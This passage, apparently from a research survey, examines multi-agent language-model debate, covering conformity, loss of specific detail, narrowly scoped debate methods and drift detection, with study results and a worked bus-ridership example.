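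The researchers then varied the pressure to agree by writing eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony before accuracy, and testing them in every combination. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87% and was lowest with two peacemakers. For a Qwen and a Llama agent, it ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% and was highest with two troublemakers. The largest gap on either test was 5.9 points. Instructions to agree can therefore reduce accuracy, but even extreme instructions usually made little difference in these debates.

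### Changes that need no peers

*The Cost of Consensus* includes the comparison that Wynn and colleagues lacked. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers in two more rounds. In the debate version, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In a second version, each copy instead read reasoning about unrelated problems from the same test. In a third, each copy saw only its own previous answer.

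The table gives the results after the last round, in percent. "Agreement" is the share of agents that gave their group's most common answer.

| Test and model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, unrelated messages | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, unrelated messages | Agreement, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 71.4 | 73.0 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 67.6 | 40.1 | 46.5 |
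| Arithmetic, Ministral | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 55.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| MMLU, Llama | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 79.6 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| MMLU, Ministral | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |

The Llama results on arithmetic are the clearest sign of influence. Reading one another's work raised the agents' agreement by 21 points over working alone, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

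Conformity can't explain Ministral's collapse on arithmetic, because its agents agreed less after the discussion. Their accuracy was 17 points lower when they read unrelated messages than when they worked alone, and another 10.6 points lower when they read relevant ones. The added text may have confused the model.

*The Cost of Consensus* also reports that agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, with the highest rate for Qwen on MMLU. If this rate includes agents that already held the answer, it is weak evidence of conformity, because 81.7% of the Qwen agents working alone also ended on their group's most common answer.

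The set-up could remove details even without pressure to agree, because the program cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly 100 words, before passing it to the other agents.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual answers more closely. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on 1,040 of them. Each agent then reconsidered those questions under three separate conditions, starting each time from its first answer: alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question.

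| What the agent did | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing only the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed its answer | 1,687 | 32.4% |

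More than a third of the agents' answers changed without any influence from peers. Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only for the 960 cases in the second row, which are 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when it answered without peers.

Even these cases must include some chance changes, since an agent that kept its answer in one solitary attempt might have changed it in another. In the published counts, the agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers but not when alone in 1,094 cases, and did the reverse in 581. These two numbers should be about equal if the peers' answers had no effect, so the 581 cases give a rough estimate of how many of the 1,094 changes were due to chance, perhaps half. The share could be smaller, because in some of the 581 cases the agent may have kept its answer only after seeing that a peer shared it.

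Strict conformity did slightly more good than harm. It corrected an error in 349 cases, introduced one in 295 and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316. It could not have helped many of the agents that started with a wrong answer. Of those that kept that answer when alone, about half had no peer with the right one. When the researchers prompted the agents most likely to follow others to be more independent, both good and bad changes became rarer, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

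Seeing the peers' reasoning raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9%, compared with 42.2% for agents that reconsidered alone. But it didn't improve the group's majority vote, which scored 77.35% over all 4,900 questions in both conditions, because the exchange of reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when alone. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Raw counts of changed answers, including those from Wynn and colleagues, are therefore a poor measure of conformity.

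### What in a message changes an answer

An agent often settles on its new answer before it writes any explanation. *Who Convinced Whom?* examined only cases in which an agent ended up changing its answer, and compared the answer the agent wrote after reasoning with the one it gave when forced to answer immediately after reading its peers' messages.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% when agents changed their answers while reconsidering alone. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. The explanation an agent writes after reading its peers therefore often doesn't show when it changed its mind, and a transcript can make a quick change look like the result of careful thought.

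The arguments may still have influenced the agents, because a model processes a message as it reads it, before it begins to reply. To see which part of a message mattered, the researchers removed either the peer's reasoning or its final-answer line. With Qwen, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the agent giving the peer's answer rather than its own by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. But reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, so the second figure doesn't measure argument quality alone.

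Hao and colleagues tested how agents respond to bad reasoning. They selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer propose a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer only stated it, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that didn't address the problem, and 87.0% when the peer added plausible but wrong reasoning about the question. The corresponding rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23.4%, 36.4% and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus.

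All three models were more likely to follow reasoning about the question than generic text. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that models agree most easily with vague messages. But the messages with reasoning were also about 100 tokens longer, and both kinds of message supported the same specific answer, so the experiment did not compare a strong claim with a weak one.

Agents also respond to who is speaking. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, describing a peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of its answer by about 1.8 for Qwen and 6.7 for Gemma. Calling the peer a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied them by only 1.1 for Qwen and 2.2 for Gemma. Trusting a peer with a good record is reasonable, so responding to a social cue is not always blind conformity.

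Whatever moves the agents, their agreement becomes less informative. *Who Convinced Whom?* estimates how many independent voters a group of three is worth:

Effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. Three agents count as three voters if they succeed and fail independently (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions that had divided the agents at first, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of working alone.

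The side with two agents usually won, as one would expect from the latent-concept theory. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and were unanimous after three rounds had settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than when the agents worked alone.

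### Persuasion, framing and default opinions

In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2025), Cau and Pansanella dispute that conformity explains why agents converge. They conclude that agents persuade one another in a structured, one-sided way and accept some opinions much more readily than others.

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, a workshop version of the study by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, describes the set-up. The 140 agents, all copies of Llama 3 8B or of Mistral 7B, discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. Each agent had an opinion on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". At each step, one agent argued for its opinion to another, which could accept, reject or ignore that opinion, moving its own by at most one point.

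The researchers worded the statement in two ways, either that the ship stays the same or that it becomes different. When opinions were evenly spread at the start, the agents converged in all four combinations of model and wording. In three of these they ended up agreeing with the statement, and in the fourth the Llama agents mildly disagreed that the ship becomes different. Simulated agents that changed their opinions at random did not converge in this way. Agents were also more likely to accept an opinion more favourable to the statement than their own.

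This is good evidence against the simplest kind of conformity, in which an agent accepts whatever its peer says, but weaker evidence that the agents were persuaded by arguments. The Mistral agents came to agree with the statement whether it was that the ship stays the same or that it becomes different. If the better arguments had persuaded them, they should have ended on the same side both times. A simpler explanation is that the agents tend to agree with the statement as worded.

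In their first preprint, Cau and colleagues (2025) named agreeableness and sycophancy as two main characteristics of the agents, but they rejected this interpretation in the journal version. In both versions, they report that agents often used fallacious arguments and often yielded to them, so even an agent that was really persuaded may not have been given good reasons.

The agents also did not settle on the neutral point of the scale, which might seem the easiest compromise. Given the statement that the ship stays the same, the Llama agents first became more neutral and then moved to agreement. If agents always moved to the position with the least content, one would expect them to stay neutral, although a scale of agreement doesn't measure how specific a claim is.

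Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, separated some of these influences. Pairs of agents from six models discussed 12 topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked what the agents thought of the statement and of its negation. An agent with a habit of agreeing will tend to accept both, even though an agent with a real opinion should accept only one.

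A statistical model then estimated how strongly each influence moved the agents. For most of the language models, the strongest influence was a pull towards a fixed opinion on each topic, generally close to the model prior. The other agent's opinion usually came second, though it tended to be stronger than that pull for GPT-4o and Grok. The tendency to agree with the statement was about as strong as these two influences in Llama and close to zero in GPT-4o and Grok, while Qwen tended to disagree with the statement.

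Two agents can therefore converge because both return to the same default opinion, with little persuasion or pressure between them. The estimate of a peer's influence measures how far an agent moved towards that peer, but not whether a good argument or mere disagreement caused the move.

### Friendly and hostile instructions

Qian varied the pressure to agree from one reply to the next. For some replies, the agent had friendly instructions to look for common ground and concede points that had merit. For others, it had hostile instructions to test each position and not agree without a substantive reason. For the rest, it had neither. With each reply, the agent also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering.

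Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies, depending on the group of models. Under hostile instructions, the range was 9.5% to 19.3%. With no instruction, it was 64.7% to 92.4%, so these models are agreeable by default, at least with peers who may already share their opinion. A separate model that read only the text of the replies mostly confirmed the agents' reports.

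In debates between two agents, the agents rarely changed their answers, choosing a different option in 4.1% to 5.2% of the replies that Qian sampled. In a further test, a private instruction made one agent oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent then changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates. The other studies found frequent changes, but the difference could have several causes, since these debates used opinion questions and newer models.

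Criticism weakened one model's support for its earlier statements. Qian asked two of the models to rate their previous position from 1 to 7 after reading either the peer's reply or neutral filler of similar length. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the reply. When both strongly agreed, the averages were almost identical, at 6.84 and 6.86. Ratings from the other model, Inkling, barely changed in either situation.

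This is the most direct evidence in these studies that peers can weaken an agent's support for a claim, but support fell after criticism, not agreement. A lower rating also doesn't show what the agent would write instead. The agent might drop a detail or add a condition that makes the claim more precise.

### An experiment on agreement and lost detail

To test whether conformity makes agents leave out details, researchers would have to vary the pressure to agree, hold everything else constant and examine what the agents write. In DelibTrace, agents lost more facts in discussion than when working alone, but they also had more material to fit into a paragraph, which could explain the loss.

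The bus question would be a suitable test. Each agent's file of town records would stay in its prompt throughout, and every reply would have the same generous word limit. All the debates would start from the same first-round messages, which include the three specific estimates. In round two, half of the agents would read their peers' messages, and the other half would read messages of equal length about an unrelated question. Within each half, some agents would have to write an answer that the others could accept, and the rest would have to write the answer that the records best supported, even if nobody else accepted it.

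Annotators who didn't know the conditions would then compare each agent's claims before and after. They would record whether the agent had kept a claim, replaced it with a different specific claim, weakened it or left it out. They would also check whether the records justified the change. Let L be the share of details needed for the council's decision that agents drop without such a justification. The effect of interest is:

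(L with peers, seeking acceptance − L with peers, best answer) − (L unrelated, seeking acceptance − L unrelated, best answer)

In a made-up example, the four shares are, in order, 60%, 35%, 30% and 25%. The first difference is 25 points and the second is 5, so the gap between them is 20 points. The instruction to seek acceptance would then reduce detail far more when agents could see their peers' claims, as expected under the conformity argument. If both differences were 25 points, the instruction would be making agents write more cautiously whether or not they had read those claims.

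The annotators' record of replaced claims would test the third step separately. If agents seeking acceptance mostly adopted Agent A's figure for the evening cut, they would be conforming without trivializing anything. Repeating the experiment with one model before and after its training on human ratings would show whether that training adds to the pressure.

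## Debating one narrow point at a time

When a question is broad, agents can easily drift off topic and a vague answer is acceptable, so one remedy is to narrow what they debate. In a scoped debate, the agents discuss one stated sub-question, criterion or point of conflict at a time. In the bus example, they might work out how many trips the town lost by ending evening service before discussing the fare.

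A structured debate sets rules for how the agents argue, such as roles, phases or a required form of argument, but it can leave the subject open. For example, the rules could require each agent to state a claim, cite a record and respond to a peer, and every claim could still concern the meaning of "ridership". Many systems both structure the debate and limit it to one narrow point at a time.

Narrowing the question mainly guards against focus diversion, because it is easier to judge whether a remark bears on "By how many trips did the evening cut reduce ridership?" than on "Why did ridership fall?" It gives less protection against trivialization, because agents can stay on the evening cut and agree that it "played a significant role". Asking for a number helps, since agents can't answer such a question with "several factors".

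Structured debate has roughly the opposite strengths to debating one narrow point at a time. If every claim needs a source, vague claims are easy to spot and challenge, but agents can still make precise, well-sourced claims about a point that doesn't affect the answer.

### Fixed forms of argument

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) tested a structured debate among three agents on medical questions. In the first round, each agent states a claim and names a medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. In the second, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent. An agent that disagrees must name a fact of its own, and it may change its answer only if it sees a stronger supporting fact or finds an error in its own reasoning.

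Besides scoring final answers, the study used a program to check how many expert-written reasoning points the agents covered on one of its two test sets. Coverage was 8.6 percentage points lower in ordinary debate than in independent answers, and the structured version recovered 5.4 percentage points of that loss. This is some of the best evidence that a fixed form can limit the loss of content, although the agents apparently still covered less than when they answered independently. Accuracy in structured debate was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate with a Qwen model and 6.0 points lower with a Llama model, but these differences could be due to chance.

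Structured debate also exposed contradictions. For each test set and procedure, Wang and Yang examined the 50 correctly answered questions on which the agents' reasoning matched least. On the two test sets, agents relied on conflicting facts in 2 and 1 of these cases after ordinary debate, and in 12 and 15 after structured debate, perhaps because vague text had hidden the conflicts in ordinary debate. Agents reached the answer by different but compatible routes in 23 and 18 cases after ordinary debate, and in none after structured debate. Wang and Yang consider this drop a success because they want agents to share their reasoning. It would be a loss in the bus debate, where each agent has its own file and the council needs all three explanations.

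Other structures let debaters choose what kind of contribution to make. *Analyze–Compose–Execute*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, describes a system in which two debaters choose before each round whether to adapt their answer to the other's, revise it independently or keep it, and whether to comment on the other's work. An observer compares their explanations point by point and decides when to stop. On 23 difficult tasks, mostly with the old model GPT-3.5-turbo, the system averaged 61.0% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for the best of four other debate methods. The researchers scored only answers, so the gain doesn't show whether the debaters stayed on the question or kept their claims specific.

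Giovannelli and Kent's *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses a much more formal structure for questions such as whether free will exists, where better reasoning could in principle overturn any position. Each agent keeps its position as a list of numbered items (a thesis, definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, counterpositions and uncertainties) and records which items depend on others. Opponents challenge individual items, and the defender refutes the challenge, concedes or defers. After an adjudicator gives a verdict, the agent edits single items instead of rewriting the whole position, so a reader can trace every change.

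The recorded dependencies provide a mechanical version of the relevance test. A challenge can affect the thesis only if a chain of dependencies connects the two. Each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim also has a strength between 0 and 1, and none can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. The strength of the thesis, in the default setting, is:

s = s̄ × n / (n + 1)

Here s̄ is the average strength of the claims the agent still holds, and n is the number of those claims. The program shows each agent which revisions would raise s the most.

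This formula could reward trivialization, because a general claim is at least as probable as any specific claim that implies it. Suppose an agent holds three specific claims, each with a strength of 0.6, so its thesis has a strength of 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. If it replaces them with three vaguer claims at 0.9, the thesis rises to 0.675. Two rules work against this. Every claim must come with a prediction that could prove it false, and an agent can't raise the strength of an existing item on its own initiative, although it can still retract weak claims and add new ones.

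The experiments, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, tracked the strength of each thesis and how the agents' positions moved, so they don't show whether claims became vaguer. The results depended on what the adjudicator scored. In debates on free will, an agent with an empiricist outlook did better than one with a supernatural outlook when the adjudicator scored only logic, but worse when it scored only duty-based ethics.

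### Tree-of-Debate: a separate debate for each subtopic

*Tree-of-Debate* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) limits the scope of the debate and gives it a fixed structure. The system compares two scientific papers on a topic supplied by the user. Two agents each represent one paper and argue that its contribution is better, while a third moderates. The debate is meant to show how the papers differ, so it does not need a winner.

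Before a debate, a program divides each paper into segments of about three sentences and retrieves the five most relevant to the topic. Each agent uses these segments to write up to three claims about what its paper contributes, with supporting evidence. It then reads the other side's claims and searches its own paper for relevant passages. The moderator uses all this material to pick three subtopics.

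Each subtopic gets its own debate with three steps. The agents present their arguments, respond to each other and then revise what they first said. An agent can concede if its paper has nothing to offer on the subtopic. The moderator then opens narrower subtopics below the current one if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the arguments have developed enough to justify more debate;
- someone has raised a useful question that remains unanswered;
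- neither paper has clearly won.

At each new level, the agents retrieve fresh evidence for the narrower topic. The tree has a maximum depth of three. Any one condition is enough to add a level, so two evenly matched papers get another level of debate even if their agents have stopped saying anything new. When all branches have ended, the moderator reads the topics and revised arguments and writes a one-paragraph comparison.

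Kargupta and colleagues found that having the agents argue directly about whose contribution was more novel "led to more surface-level arguments", so they had them argue about whose was better instead. They give no figures for this, but it fits the idea that a narrow topic is not enough to prevent shallow arguments if the question is worded in a way that invites general answers.

Five graduate researchers chose 100 pairs of papers they knew well and rated the summaries. Breadth measures whether the summary covers the major points, and context measures whether it explains the similarities and differences it mentions. Factuality is the share of sentences that are true. The table gives the scores out of 100, separately for pairs that address the same task with different methods and pairs that address different tasks.

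| Procedure | Breadth, same task | Context, same task | Factuality, same task | Breadth, different tasks | Context, different tasks | Factuality, different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tree-of-Debate | 94.6 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.4 |
| Subtopics merged into one debate | 80.4 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 72.2 | 89.7 |
| No retrieval for each subtopic | 88.1 | 88.1 | 78.2 | 83.9 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
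| One model, direct comparison | 91.1 | 75.6 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 92.8 |
| One model, summaries then comparison | 86.3 | 72.0 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 94.5 |

The second row shows the results of a test of scoping, in which the agents had to debate all the subtopics together. The breadth and context scores fell by 14 to 26 points, and breadth was lower than for a single model that held no debate. The merged version also involved fewer exchanges, however, so some of the loss could come from less discussion. A fairer test would give the merged debate the same number of messages. Each researcher also rated the pairs they had chosen, so there was no second opinion to check the scores against.

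None of the three ratings measures how specific a summary is, and one published example suggests that they can miss trivialization. In it, two agents debate papers about teaching systems. TreeInstruct asks students questions to help them debug code, and Bridge uses experts' decisions to help tutors correct mistakes in mathematics. The agents defend these different approaches in the first-level debate, but one level down, on "adaptive guidance", each proposes a hybrid of the two. The agent for Bridge says its hybrid "combines the strengths of both approaches", and the agent for TreeInstruct says almost the same. Kargupta and colleagues note that agents start to suggest new methods when they lack evidence for a very narrow claim.

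The final summary of this debate does not mention that one system is for code and the other for mathematics. It contrasts "adaptive structured planning" with "context-aware expert decision embedding". A single model's summary, written without debate, mentions both subjects and that the mathematics system is for pupils in the first to fifth grades. Kargupta and colleagues criticize that summary as "overly specific, extractive and unnatural" and prefer the one from the debate. For a teacher choosing between the systems, the missing subjects would matter more than the style.

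### Localized debate: arguing over the first conflict

A moderator has to guess which subtopics are worth a debate. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, let the agents' own disagreements decide. Their method, localized debate, is for questions that require a chain of facts, such as who someone's paternal grandfather was. It keeps a list of settled claims, P, which starts empty, and repeats these steps:

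1. Three copies of a model each write a step-by-step solution, using the question, the supplied documents and P.
2. The model converts each solution into an ordered chain of single claims. If the final answers agree, the program stops.
3. Otherwise, the model scans the chains from the beginning and describes the first conflict. For each agent i, it gives the number tᵢ of the claim at which that conflict appears.
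4. Each agent receives its own claims 1 to tᵢ and the competing claims, then defends or revises its position. It discards everything after claim tᵢ.
5. The model proposes a replacement claim, Z, with supporting quotations.
6. The program checks that Z is still about the subject and relation in the question, and that every quotation appears word for word in the documents. If Z passes, the program adds it to P and returns to the first step. If Z fails, the agents' answers go to a majority vote.

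The agents can't reopen a claim in P, which prevents them from arguing about it again but also preserves any mistake in it. The program allows at most ten passes before it takes a vote.

In one published example, three agents move from a general answer to a specific one. They are asked where the band Buck-Tick comes from, and the documents describe it as "a Japanese rock band, formed in Fujioka, Gunma in 1983". Two agents answer "Japan" and one gives the expected answer, "Fujioka, Gunma". A majority vote would have chosen Japan, but after one round of debate on the band's origin, all three agents name the town.

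This example also shows a weakness of looking for conflicts. "Japan" and "Fujioka, Gunma" don't contradict each other, since the town is in Japan. The model treated them as a conflict, but it might miss other cases where one answer is only less specific than another. If all three agents had answered "Japan", the program would have stopped without a debate. The check in the last step wouldn't catch the vaguer answer, because the same sentence from the documents supports both.

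It is also unclear how much restricting the debate to short segments helps. In the Buck-Tick example, the segment for one agent contains only the claim that a different musician, Hayden, is a Canadian singer-songwriter, yet the agent still corrects its answer. In the other published example, about the grandfather of an Irish earl, the conflict is at the last claim of every chain, so the segments are the complete chains. In both cases, the short description of the conflict may have focused the agents more than the restriction to segments did.

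Gao and colleagues tested localized debate on ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using four sets of multi-step questions. Another model judged whether each answer matched the reference. Localized debate had the highest average accuracy for every model, beating the best alternative by 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points. It scored higher than the best alternative in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, the same in one and lower in three. The largest gain in any one combination was 7.2 points, on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four steps.

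But the alternatives did not use the same amount of compute. Self-consistency voted among only three answers. Based on the steps above, a single pass of localized debate that reaches a conflict uses about eleven model calls, and then generates three more solutions if the repair passes. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts.

The only ablation, an experiment that removes or changes part of a method, tested the final check. On questions where the strict check had rejected at least one repair, accuracy was 56.0% with that check, 49.4% with a looser one and 48.4% when the program accepted every repair. These results support checking claims against the documents, but the ablation didn't test whether narrowing the debate helped. Researchers could test that by letting the agents debate their complete solutions while keeping every other step the same.

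### One criterion at a time

The clearest test of scoping comes from Feng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *M-MAD*, a system for judging translations. Professional evaluators often mark each error in a translation as major or minor and then calculate a score:

Score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

M-MAD divides this work into four criteria: accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. For each one, GPT-4o mini lists the errors and rates their severity. Two agents then debate the list, one in support and one against, for up to three rounds. If they can't agree, the original list stands. A final judge merges the four lists and removes duplicates.

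Feng and colleagues varied both the split and the subject of the debate. The table shows how closely each version matched human evaluations of Chinese-to-English translations, on a combined measure where higher is better.

| Procedure | Match with human evaluations |
|---|---|
| All criteria together, no debate | 0.784 |
| All criteria together, with debate (three versions) | 0.665 to 0.728 |
| Separate criteria, no debate | 0.802 |
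| Separate criteria, debate on severity | 0.808 |
| Separate criteria, debate with no set focus | 0.737 |
| Separate criteria, debate on the type of error | 0.666 |

Splitting the criteria helped much more than debating them. In a separate ablation, removing the split from the complete system lowered the score by 0.041, while removing the debate lowered it by 0.006. Even with separate criteria, letting agents discuss anything gave worse results than having no debate, and requiring them to discuss the type of error gave even worse results.

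The relevance test helps explain this, since debating a narrow point is only useful if the answer depends on it. Severity affects the score directly, because a major error counts five times as much as a minor one. The type of error isn't in the formula, so debating whether an awkward phrase is a matter of style or fluency should be a diversion. That debate evidently did more than waste time, perhaps because agents who disputed an error's type ended up removing the error.

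A system can also match the human score while finding different errors, and so give the translator quite different advice. In one published example, involving a description of a watch, the human evaluator marked four minor errors, all for awkward wording. M-MAD also ended with four minor errors, so both scores were −4, but only one of its errors was stylistic. The others were a mistranslation and two omissions.

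### Asking for decisive tests

Another way to narrow a debate is to make the agents say what would settle it. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, did this for two agents that disagree about whether a model's response contains an error. They prompt each agent to name two to four concrete checks that would decide between the two answers, such as whether the response breaks a stated requirement. The agent applies each check to both sides and reports which side passes. It must also quote evidence, acknowledge the other side's best point, name a possible flaw in its own argument and give its confidence. A judge then decides.

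The instruction closely resembles the relevance test, since an agent can use a check to decide between two answers only if different results would support different answers. It also discourages vague claims, because an agent can't report a pass or a fail on "the response has some weaknesses".

An independent rater examined claims from debates in which the agents initially disagreed. This collaborative procedure produced more supported claims that could each settle the verdict on their own than procedures in which agents competed to win or tried to reach agreement. The count is based on what agents said and is close to a measure of diversion. It doesn't directly measure specificity, though a claim that settles the verdict is unlikely to be vague.

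The effect on the verdicts was smaller. The researchers scored them with F2, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding errors more than it penalizes false alarms. When GPT-4o mini debated Llama 3.1 70B and also acted as judge, the collaborative procedure averaged 83.5 over ten runs, compared with 82.1 for debates that sought agreement and 62.1 for competitive ones. GPT-4o mini scored 81.0 alone. In a single run with two copies of GPT-4o mini, the collaborative procedure scored 80.9, below the 82.2 that one copy scored alone, so the benefit seems to depend on using different models.

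It is also unclear whether the decisive tests were responsible, because Chen and colleagues never removed the instruction to name them. When they removed the quotations, the confidence ratings and the search for flaws one after another, the average F2 fell only from 86.2 to 85.6.

### Scoping the bus debate

Holding a separate debate for each cause, the obvious way to narrow the bus question, would give the agents no reason to discuss why their three estimates add up to 60,000 more than the 180,000 trips the town lost. Each debate could stay on its subject and confirm one agent's estimate, leaving the total unchanged.

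It would be better to start with the surplus and ask narrow questions about it. The first might be which classes the college moved online. If the answer shows that Agent A has already counted all of Agent C's 30,000 trips, a surplus of 30,000 remains.

The second question might be how many daytime trips the town lost. Suppose the answer is 60,000, so the other 120,000 lost trips were in the evening. Agent B blames the fare for 100,000 lost trips. At most 60,000 of those can be daytime trips, so at least 40,000 must be evening trips. Agent A blames the evening cut for 110,000. The two estimates therefore add up to at least 150,000 evening trips, 30,000 more than the town lost. The agents now know that the remaining surplus is in the evening trips, and that either one of them has overestimated those losses or both have counted the same riders.

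The models could then hold a third debate on whether those riders would return if the evening buses came back but the fare stayed at $2.00. The council needs to know this before it chooses between restoring the buses and lowering the fare, and the question would never come up if the models only debated each cause separately.

### Bad splits, lost connections and the final merge

Someone has to choose these questions, and a bad choice can do more harm than setting no scope, as the debates about error types show. The questions can also leave out the right answer. If the town had changed its counting method in 2024, an agent that said so in a debate on the evening cut, the fare or the college would seem off topic. Tree-of-Debate has a similar limit, because the moderator must link each subtopic to a claim that one of the papers' agents has already made.

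Splitting a question can also hide connections between its parts. In M-MAD's watch example, the separate evaluators flagged the same awkward phrase, "the 12 number", under all four criteria, much as the bus estimates counted some riders twice. The final judge is there partly to remove such duplicates. Removing it lowered the match with human evaluations by 0.011, almost twice as much as removing the debate did. Localized debate would be unlikely to find the surplus in the bus figures, because the agents' estimates don't contradict each other. The surplus appears only when someone adds the estimates and compares the sum with the total.

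Finally, someone has to combine the results, which can make them general again. The moderator in Tree-of-Debate writes its summary from the revised arguments and doesn't see the original passages, so it can't restore details the agents have dropped. After three debates about the buses, a moderator could still write that "service and price both reduced ridership, and their effects overlap", which would be true but would omit every figure the agents had worked out.

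None of these studies measured whether claims became more or less specific during a debate. The evidence for localized debate is about accuracy, and M-MAD mainly measured agreement with human scores. The ratings of breadth and the coverage of expert reasoning points are closer to measures of specificity, but a summary can mention every major point in vague terms. To measure how much detail is lost when the results are combined, researchers could check whether the final answer still implies each claim that a narrow debate had settled. "Service and price both reduced ridership" would fail this check because it omits the 60,000 daytime trips, the evening classes and the 30,000 riders whom two agents may have counted twice.

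## Catching drift and keeping evidence and disagreement in view

Scoping a debate is meant to prevent both failures before the agents start talking. Other remedies work during the debate, either by detecting that it is getting worse and intervening, or by controlling what the agents read so that they keep seeing opposing answers and evidence.

FOCUS requires the right answer. Becker and colleagues built DRIFTJudge to detect drift without it, using only the question and two versions of the group's answer.

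### How often DRIFTJudge is right

After each round, DRIFTJudge compares the group's new answer with the previous one and picks the better one. If it picks the previous answer, the program treats the round as drift. The judge is a copy of the agents' own model, so any benefit should come from the procedure and not from a stronger model.

The judge's prompt mentions relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so the judge might notice if the agents replaced three causes and their figures with "several factors". But it sees only the answers, so it couldn't detect that the agents had spent a round on the meaning of "ridership" if they left their answer unchanged.

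On MMLU-Pro, DRIFTJudge had a recall of 0.57, the share of drifting cases it caught. Its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly left alone, was 0.92. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was only 0.15. If p is the share of cases that drift, these figures imply:

0.57p / [0.57p + 0.08(1 − p)] = 0.15

This gives p ≈ 0.024, or 24 drifting cases in every 1,000.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
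|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| No drift | 78 | 898 | 976 |

About five in six alarms are false. The judge's overall accuracy is 91%, lower than the 97.6% it would reach by never raising an alarm.

The cases seem to be single rounds, because about 13% of the debates drifted at some point but the score fell in only about 2% of rounds. A seven-round debate has six comparisons, so if false alarms are independent, a debate with no drift has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

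### Feedback or a second attempt

Becker and colleagues tested two responses to an alarm. DRIFTPolicy adds a fourth agent that gives the others feedback at the end of the drifting round. The agent is told in its prompt that the discussion is going badly and is given the error types from the human annotation, including going off topic and overgeneralization. Regeneration deletes the round and has the agents redo it once.

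In the first test, the program decided when to apply a remedy using FOCUS, which requires the known answers. Out of 373 MMLU-Pro debates with Llama-3.1-70B, an average of 49.0 drifted without a remedy, 39.7 with DRIFTPolicy (19% fewer) and 35.7 with regeneration (27% fewer). The paper's headline figure for DRIFTPolicy is 31%. Its conclusion links this figure to "weaker agents", so it may refer to Qwen2-7B, but the published counts are for Llama.

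Even the smaller reductions depend on perfect detection. A program that can detect that the answer has just got worse doesn't need either remedy, because it could restore the previous answer.

The second test used DRIFTJudge as the trigger. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro in rounds one and seven, in percent.

| Model and decision method | No remedy | DRIFTPolicy | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
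| Llama, voting | 60.3 → 55.7 | 63.3 → 60.1 | 59.0 → 56.4 |
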